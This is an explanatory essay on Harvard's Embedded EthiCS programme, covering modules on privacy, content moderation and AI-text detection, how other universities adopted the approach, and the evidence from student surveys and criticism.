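The 2019 schedule for Harvard University's *CS 208 (Applied Privacy for Data Science)* has two classes on law and policy but no Embedded EthiCS session. The 2022 schedule includes one on 10 March, with readings from Nissenbaum and a separate assignment. The course, now CS 2080, kept the session in spring 2025. Alice Huang, an Embedded EthiCS fellow, developed the 2025 session with the course staff, using some of Gibert's material from 2022.

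Harvard University's slides *Contextual Integrity Meets Differential Privacy* (2025) turn the theory that Kennedy used for tiny sensors into something close to a procedure. An information norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the "transmission principle" (the terms on which the information may be passed on). A family doctor may send a patient's record to a specialist if the patient consents and the specialist keeps it confidential. Sending the record to the patient's employer instead would break the norm. Students identify the setting and its goals, write down the norm, find what a new practice disrupts, and ask whether the disruption undermines those goals. Then they decide whether the practice should change.

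They tried this method on a Zoom feature that marked anyone who had been out of the application for more than 30 seconds. The method depends on finding a familiar counterpart for a new setting, such as a physical classroom for an online one. One slide has a blank where the counterpart for talking to conversational AI would go. How to fill it is a good question, because people expect different things of a doctor, a friend and a library.

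In one exercise from the session, a fictional Asian man, Mr. E, takes part in a survey of voters in his town. The investigators publish differentially private results showing that Asian residents are almost always registered Democrats and other residents almost always Republicans. Mr. E's boss, a Republican, reads the study and concludes that Mr. E is probably a Democrat. Mr. E feels that this has violated his privacy.

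Differential privacy's guarantee held here. The results would have been much the same without Mr. E, so his boss could have drawn the same conclusion even if Mr. E had refused to take part. This is the tyranny of the minority again, and Mr. E could not have prevented it by being careful with his own answers. The syllabus, Harvard University's *CS2080* (2025), describes differential privacy as guaranteeing that a published result reveals nothing about any single individual, which is too strong if "reveals" includes this sort of inference. The course's last lecture, *Conclusions* (Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan, 2025), is more careful and warns that an adversary may still infer sensitive attributes.

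The session ends with the 2020 US census. Students compare differential privacy with swapping, an older method that exchanges some records between households, and ask which better respects the law and the purposes of the census. The slides also present a proposal by the researchers Sebastian Benthall and Rachel Cummings to add a sixth parameter, which would record how the information travels, such as how much noise is added. An engineer could then state a technical guarantee and a social norm in one description. This module ties the ethics to the technical material more closely than most because students learn where the course's main tool stops working.

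### Mill and "fake news"

A company that removes posts containing harmful falsehoods may protect the public, but it also gains power over what people can say and hear.

The pilot module on content moderation was part of a course on networks, in which students modelled how ideas and influence spread. The module was about whether social media companies are morally obliged to suppress "fake news" and, if so, which content they should suppress and how. Students distinguished hard from soft censorship, which is roughly the difference between blocking content and making it harder to find or less attractive to share.

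They also read parts of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he can't be wrong about it. He adds that even a mistaken opinion may contain part of the truth, and that people who never hear a true belief challenged come to hold it as a "dead dogma", without understanding the reasons for it. The class also considered an opposing argument, reconstructed from a *New York Times* editorial, that Facebook must suppress fake news because it interferes with democratic government.

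Mill's arguments apply better to opinions than to fabricated reports. An invented story about a candidate's arrest doesn't help readers understand their own beliefs if they don't know it's invented. But Mill's point about fallibility still applies to whoever decides which stories are invented. In the assignment, students chose a strategy and argued about whether Facebook was obliged to adopt it, so they could not defend "doing something" in the abstract.

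### Rival designs in CS 50

The fall 2020 module for CS 50 came during a presidential election and asked for a choice between specific designs. Magnani and Kennedy, in *Democracy and the Digital Public Sphere*, took their standard from the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, who describe five rights and opportunities that a democratic public sphere needs. In plain terms they are:

- **Rights:** basic liberties such as free expression and association.
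- **Expression:** a fair chance to put one's views to others.
- **Access:** a fair chance to get reliable information on public matters.
- **Diversity:** a fair chance to hear a range of views.
- **Communicative power:** a fair chance to join with others, discuss shared concerns and act on them.

In one class exercise, Twitter detects offensive language and nudges the user to reconsider before posting. A designer proposes going further by publicly flagging offensive posts and keeping repeat offenders' posts out of the newsfeed, though anyone could still find them on the offenders' own pages. The assignment uses the same format for Facebook, which could either attach a warning to stories that fact-checkers had rejected or stop people from sharing them.

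The five headings help because students judging by "free speech" alone would favour the milder design almost every time. Blocking a false story limits expression but may improve access to reliable information. Keeping abusive users out of the newsfeed reduces their audience but may also let the people they would have driven away take part. But the list doesn't rank the five headings, so students who agree about a design's effects can still choose differently.

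The course's regular teaching staff led the discussions. Magnani and Kennedy trained them by running through the activity, and wrote a grading rubric with possible arguments on both sides. They suggest that another version could focus on misinformation and echo chambers, and that a more advanced class could build the designs it imagines.

### The Grover exercise

The fall 2021 module for CS 187, a course on computational linguistics, also covered automated moderation. Students already knew how to generate text with GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020. They considered Grover, a system that researchers built in 2019 to write and recognise fake news articles. In *Free Speech and Content Moderation Online*, Lasater-Guttmann had them label cases as ethically impermissible, permissible or obligatory. The first cases involved people posting online, the next involved human moderators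 removing posts, and the last involved Grover removing every post it identified as AI-written.

Mill was useful here for a less familiar distinction between the rules for speaking and the rules for censoring. It may be wrong to post a falsehood and also wrong for someone else to take it down.

In the worksheet, Grover misses 2% of AI-written posts (its false negative rate) and wrongly removes 2% of human posts (its false positive rate). Lasater-Guttmann told students that this would remove about 6.2 million human posts a day in the United States, which implies 310 million human posts a day (6.2 million ÷ 0.02). The share of removals that are mistakes also depends on the daily number of AI posts, which the worksheet doesn't give, so the table assumes three different totals. The middle one, 14.4 million a day, comes from the worksheet's question about AI posts appearing 10,000 times a minute.

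| AI posts a day | AI posts removed | Human posts removed | Human share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million | 3.04 million | 6.2 million | 67% |
| 14.4 million | 14.1 million | 6.2 million | 31% |
| 310 million | 303.8 million | 6.2 million | 2% |

If AI posts are rare, most removals are mistakes even when a detector correctly classifies 98% of AI posts and 98% of human posts. Mistakes fall to half of removals only when AI writes 2% of the posts. As AI posts become more common, mistakes make up a smaller share of removals, but the detector still removes 6.2 million human posts every day. A platform could truthfully report that 98% of its removals were correct while silencing people on that scale.

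The 2% rates are from the 2021 exercise. A teacher using it now should replace them with a current detector's measured rates on short social media posts. These may differ a good deal from its rates on news articles. The number of wrongful removals is proportional to the false positive rate, so a rate of 0.1% would mean 310,000 a day.

On the worksheet, students also consider whether removal should depend on a post's content, since a blanket rule would delete harmless AI-written weather reports. In another question, they suppose that all the false positives are posts by a minority group, such as people writing in African-American Vernacular English. The overall rate would still be 2%, but that group would bear the entire burden, a disparity as great as any in the fairness modules.

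Lasater-Guttmann thought the worksheet format was very successful for a course taught through labs, but that the cases were too varied. Students reached compelling but very different conclusions about speech, censorship and automation, which made it difficult to bring the whole class back together for discussion. She would focus every case on one concern, such as misinformation. The essay topic was already narrower. Students wrote about whether platforms should moderate AI-written posts by the same guidelines as human ones.

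### Chatbots and deepfakes

Later modules cover the companies and tools that produce the content rather than the platform's rules. Entwistle's *Moral Responsibility and Social Networks* (2024), taught in CS 51 in spring 2023, had students assess which user actions, if any, Facebook is responsible for. One of the module's topics was "intervening agents", people whose own choices come between a company's design and the harm. A chatbot's maker can't blame harm on intervening agents as easily, because its own product writes the words.

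The module on chatbot companies' responsibilities that the Harvard Gazette described in November 2025 was part of the computational linguistics course, which had earlier used Grover. In the previous academic year, "Advanced Computer Vision", where Donohue had taught facial recognition, had a module on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). Students examined how the technology behind online misinformation could also help authenticate content and restore trust. The module therefore covered tools that engineers could build, while the Grover exercise was mostly about what to remove. The repository has no entries for these two modules, so teachers elsewhere can borrow the topics but not the cases, readings or assignments.

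## Who has reused the modules, and do they work?

A teacher can borrow from Embedded EthiCS by adapting a module's content, copying its format, or bringing philosophers into computer science courses. Several universities have brought in philosophers, and most of them credit Harvard. There is much less evidence that anyone has reused a particular module, and the best evidence comes from Harvard.

### From CS 181 to CS 290

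Lasater-Guttmann's 2022 module on responsibility, built around the healthcare algorithm, later moved from CS 181 to CS 290, a seminar for students doing research. Embedded EthiCS describes the new version on a public teaching site, under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. CS 290 had previously used a quite different topic, but the teachers wanted one relevant to the whole class, including students of computational theory who may never build a product.

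In the original module, students drew a causal chain back from the algorithm's failure. In CS 290, students consider a case in which a self-driving car has killed a pedestrian. They receive an incomplete chain that runs from the crash back to the vehicle's engineers, then to computer vision researchers and then to machine learning theorists. They complete the chain, then decide who, if anyone, should be held accountable and who has a duty to make amends.

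The longer chain gives the theorists a role in the story. But students no longer make a design decision themselves before learning what it caused, which was the cleverest part of the original.

Before class, students read Nissenbaum's article "Computing and Accountability" and find a recent computing scandal to analyse. The teachers write in their notes that computer science students respond best to new examples, even when the philosophical point is old. They also address the worry that students will decide they are too far from the crash to have any duties. They reply that they want students to consider when such duties might arise, not to convince them of a particular one. The session takes 110 minutes, including an hour for the group exercise and its discussion.

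So a module can be adapted to a very different kind of course, at least when people in the same programme adapt it. Searches turned up no published adaptation of a Harvard module at another university. Some may well exist, since many teachers keep their materials on private course sites.

### What an outside teacher would have to add

A panel with funding from the Mozilla Foundation reviewed more than forty teaching modules on responsible computing. The reviews, hosted by Bemidji State University, advise teachers on what to consider before adopting a module. They cover at least three Harvard modules from spring 2020, all reviewed in December 2021.

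Bemidji State University's *Discrimination in Machine Learning* (2022) warns that teachers using the PredPol module from CS 181 will need substantial background in both the philosophy and the sociology of discrimination. The panel thought one reading was too little for students and suggested more readings, or an earlier course in a subject such as ethics or social stratification. Teachers would also have to write their own marking rubric.

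The CS 265 privacy module requires no background in philosophy, so the panel thought it could work for undergraduates too. But Bemidji State University's *Privacy and Big Data* (2022) notes that the public materials contain only a summary of the goals, brief accounts of the three cases and an outline of the activities. A teacher would have to research the cases and choose the readings. The reviewers also recommend adding a fourth case, such as job advertisements that vary by user, to show that big data rarely affects everyone equally.

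The third module was about Amazon's 2010 decision to stop hosting WikiLeaks. Bemidji State University's *Ownership and Privacy* (2022) calls the module a "skeletal outline". To improve the discussion, the reviewers sensibly suggest having students assume that WikiLeaks broke no law and that Amazon acted on its own policy, so that they have to argue about a company's right to decide how customers use its servers.

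Some later entries are fuller. The Grover exercise, for example, has a worksheet that another teacher could update with new numbers. But an open licence removes only the legal obstacle to reuse. These three modules would take the most work for a computer scientist with no philosopher to consult, who is also the teacher a ready-made module would help most.

### Borrowing the format

*Embedded EthiCS Module*, Micha's slides for a University of Southern California course on fair and efficient social decision-making (CSCI 699), keeps Harvard's format but uses different exercises. Micha credits Harvard with the approach, restates its goals, and credits the slides to Nisarg Shah, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The format may therefore have reached California through Toronto's programme.

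In one exercise, students play a city official with $700,000 to spend. The options are a school kitchen ($400,000), lights for safer play ($300,000), bike lanes ($300,000) and a park ($600,000). Seven residents have rated each project from 1 to 10 without seeing the costs. The city can afford any two of the first three projects, but the park would leave too little for anything else.

Students could choose whatever makes residents happiest in total. Or they could apply a fairness condition called the *core*, which the city's choice meets only if no group of residents could take its proportional share of the budget and fund something every member would prefer. Here each resident's share is $100,000. Suppose the city builds the park, but three residents would all be happier with just the bike lanes. The park fails the condition because their combined $300,000 would pay for the lanes.

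This is close to the Harvard pattern, since students use a definition from the course to make a decision that affects people. Micha also asks students, first as the mayor and then as a resident, whether an algorithm, city officials or a residents' assembly should decide. Spradley used the perspectives of judges and detainees in a similar way in CS 109A, though the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

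The University of Toronto's own repository, *Modules*, lists eight modules on topics such as addictive game design and what recommender systems should aim for. Some topics, including contact tracing, overlap with Harvard's. In Toronto's *Contact Tracing*, first-year students learn how a graph can represent contacts between people, then learn that someone could infer private information from a tracing system. Harvard's CS 265 used contact tracing to teach graduate students about rights and the common good.

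Harvard's licence requires only credit, while Toronto's also forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. A company could use Harvard's modules in a paid training course, but it would need Toronto's permission to use Toronto's modules that way. A teacher who published combined material from both would have to follow Toronto's terms.

Some ethics modules are not based on Harvard's. Kaelbling, Booth and colleagues wrote four ethics labs for a machine learning course at MIT, including one on fairness and one on word embeddings, and their page doesn't credit Harvard.

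### Philosophers in other universities' courses

The Harvard Gazette reported in 2025 that Harvard had helped Stanford, Toronto, the Technion in Israel and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln launch programmes. The Gazette is Harvard's own news service, so the other universities' accounts are better evidence.

The University of Nebraska–Lincoln credits Harvard most clearly. Its *Practical Ethics and Social Responsibility Outside the Philosophy Classroom* says that the programme follows Harvard's model on a smaller scale. Philosophy graduate students develop the modules under a volunteer director, Adam Thompson. According to the university's *History of the Embedded Ethics Program*, a $20,000 grant paid for a one-year graduate teaching post that took the programme beyond its pilot. The programme has lasted, with graduate students assigned to computer vision and data mining courses in spring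 2026, but it could easily collapse because it depends on a volunteer and small grants.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes Stanford's programme as a collaboration with researchers who had launched Harvard's. Its first fellow was Katie Creel (Stanford University, 2022), who has since joined the team at Northeastern University in Boston. People often take the practice with them when they move to another university. A teacher who wrote Toronto's first two modules later started a programme at the University of California, Santa Barbara, according to the student newspaper Daily Nexus.

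It is less clear how much Toronto's programme drew on Harvard's. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* doesn't mention Harvard and describes the programme, which began in 2020, as one of the first in the world. *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025) includes Toronto among the programmes that followed Harvard's pilot, but says that some universities started independently and others through Mozilla grants or advice from Harvard.

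Toronto's programme now has more than 10,000 enrolments a year, whereas Harvard's had reached about 9,500 students in total by spring 2023. A student who takes several courses with modules counts as several enrolments. Toronto also trains others through webinars, and a series in May 2024 drew 88 academics from 64 institutions, though attendance doesn't show whether they started programmes.

For the Technion, the Gazette's sentence is the only evidence.

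The newest group is the Computing Alliance of Hispanic-Serving Institutions (CAHSI). Harvard helped nine of its members, including New Mexico State University and two California State University campuses, pilot ethics teaching focused on AI. UTEP's *CUE-M* (2024) records a National Science Foundation award of $995,830 for the project, running from November 2024 to April 2026. The plan was for pairs of philosophy and computer science professors to write open-source modules using approaches from both Harvard and Northeastern. CAHSI also credits both universities. If the modules are published, they could show how well the approach works in departments with fewer resources than Harvard's.

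### Staffing modules without a doctoral programme

Harvard relies on philosophy doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and many colleges have neither. Northeastern has no philosophy doctoral programme, so it started with postdoctoral researchers. After the pilot, the philosophy and computer science departments jointly hired two permanent teachers. According to Basl and colleagues, designing and delivering modules replaces one of their standard courses. The programme therefore doesn't have to find and train a new person whenever a fellowship ends.

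Northeastern's modules also share one framework, value analysis in design, and students take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before their first module. Teachers can therefore spend less of a short session on basic concepts. Harvard requires no such course, and its fellows use whichever philosophical approach suits the topic.

A small college may not be able to afford permanent posts, though. It could ask an ethicist to design a module and train the course's usual staff to teach it, as Magnani and Kennedy did in CS 50. *Democratizing Computing Ethics* describes a different approach at Franklin & Marshall College in Pennsylvania, where students and faculty wrote seven modules together. Other teachers can request these modules through a form.

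### What the surveys measured

Harvard's pilot ran in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018, and students filled in a short survey after each session. *Embedded EthiCS* reports that more than 80% of respondents in every course, and more than 90% in five of them, agreed that the session was interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in later computer science classes. About a quarter wrote comments. Most of the comments were enthusiastic, though some students wanted more depth or background.

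These are good results for a new programme, but they measure students' enjoyment and interest, not whether they learned anything. The founders argued that before-and-after surveys in a single course would be of little use because each module is deliberately small. They wanted instead to follow students for years, including into their careers.

Kopec and colleagues (2022) argued in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* that embedded ethics had spread faster than the evidence for its benefits. They reported positive results from Northeastern's modules.

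The University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* summarises three further studies, all by Diane Horton and colleagues. The first, from 2022, looked at two modules in a second programming course. Students became significantly more interested in ethics and technology, and significantly more confident in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues. These are measures of attitudes and confidence, and a student could finish a module more confident but no better at noticing an ethical problem.

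Harvard hopes that the effects of modules compound across a degree. In the 2023 study, Horton and colleagues found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number, spread over a degree, may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. That is awkward for Harvard, which wants ethics in as many courses as possible. But it doesn't rule out compounding, because the program's founders hoped to build a habit of ethical reasoning, and practice could keep strengthening a habit after attitudes have levelled off.

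The 2024 study *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* came closest to measuring conduct. Horton and colleagues examined whether students went on to learn more about ethics on their own, whether they were better at recognising ethical issues in an internship or research job, and whether they thought the modules had helped them there. The results suggest that modules can have these effects, though the researchers say the questions need further study.

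Some of the comments on the Schwartz Reisman Institute's page describe things students did. One student paid for accessibility features that nobody had asked for, and another handled personal data more carefully. These comments are encouraging, but the programme chose which ones to publish, and they don't show what the students would have done without the modules. Toronto is also running a multi-year study comparing students who took modules with a control group. This is a stronger design if the two groups were similar to begin with.

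A 2026 evaluation by Muchuwa and Wilson at Franklin & Marshall covers a whole computing ethics course, so it provides little evidence about one-session modules. Students called the course and its discussions "urgent and relevant", which again reflects how they felt about it.

All these researchers evaluated teaching at their own institutions, and none of the results directly shows that students became more skilled. A simple test, based on Grosz's "money team" exercise, would be to give a design task that doesn't mention ethics to students who have taken several modules and to similar students who have taken none, then count how many in each group raise the ethical problem.

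### The students who stayed away

*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, published in The Harvard Crimson in April 2023, gives a much less flattering picture than the pilot surveys. Its writer, Sage Lattman, attended a CS 51 session where about 50 of the course's nearly 200 students turned up. The session was poorly timed, two days after the midterm exam, and attendance was expected but not compulsory.

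Low attendance also limits what a survey taken after class can show. If 80% of those 50 students had found the session interesting, that would be 40 people, or about a fifth of the course. Attendance may have been much better during the pilot, but a survey of the students who attended can't measure the opinions of those who stayed away. Students who think of computer science as separate from ethics are presumably the most likely to skip, and Huzeyfe Demirtas, a fellow in the programme, told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that he particularly wants to reach them.

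The session, which appears to have been Entwistle's module on responsibility, covered the difference between forward- and backward-looking responsibility, then cases about Facebook's housing advertisements and Amazon's hiring algorithm. Lattman thought most of the answers were obvious. She also left without knowing how to foresee a harm, or what to do if a manager asked her to write a harmful algorithm. This seems the most useful criticism in the article. An engineer can know that she would be responsible and still not know whether to object, refuse or resign, and a module could teach that directly.

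Naomi Bashkansky, a computer science student involved in Harvard's AI safety group, likewise said that students usually know in advance which answer the lecturer wants. That complaint is fair for a question like whether to harm a vulnerable group, but it is harder to make about Dishaw's drug-prevention groups or the conflicting definitions of fairness, where every option has a serious drawback.

Another student, Alexander Pedersen, said his first module was very good and the later ones "almost funny-bad". He thought many of the philosophers didn't know the technical material well enough. He remembered his machine learning module as a philosophical concept and "some flow chart", both unrelated to the course. He would have preferred to study how biased data affect predictions.

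The flow chart sounds like the causal chain in Lasater-Guttmann's 2022 module, though The Harvard Crimson doesn't say which year the student took the course. If it was that module, it covered a closely related problem, a label that made a model underestimate Black patients' needs. The student remembered the diagram but not the connection, which suggests that the person designing a class has to make the link to the technical material much more obvious than seems necessary.

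Other students were more positive. Amy Zhou said the sessions had made her think about the world in different ways, although she found it hard to turn philosophy into practical programming decisions. Annabel Lowe, who was also taking CS 51, enjoyed the real-world applications and thought the programme was very important but could be improved. We can't tell from a few interviews how common these views are.

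Salil Vadhan, who taught CS 120, replied that his students had generally welcomed the break from technical material. He said the module was closely tied to the course, with a homework problem on modelling ideas of fairness mathematically. Alison Simmons, the programme's co-founder, said feedback had been extremely positive and that the format could reach many students without a full set of team-taught seminars. She expected repeated modules to have an effect, but said it would take time to measure because the real test is what graduates do in industry.

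Six months later, Wang reported in *Beyond Embedding Ethics* that one student had skipped the module in CS 121, a theory course, because the assignment wasn't graded. The student said that many classmates had done the same. Another student wrote the CS 51 essay but never got a grade. The founders had recommended from the start that assignments count towards the course grade. Kopec told Wang that the programme depends on computer science professors to integrate the material well, and that they have limited time.
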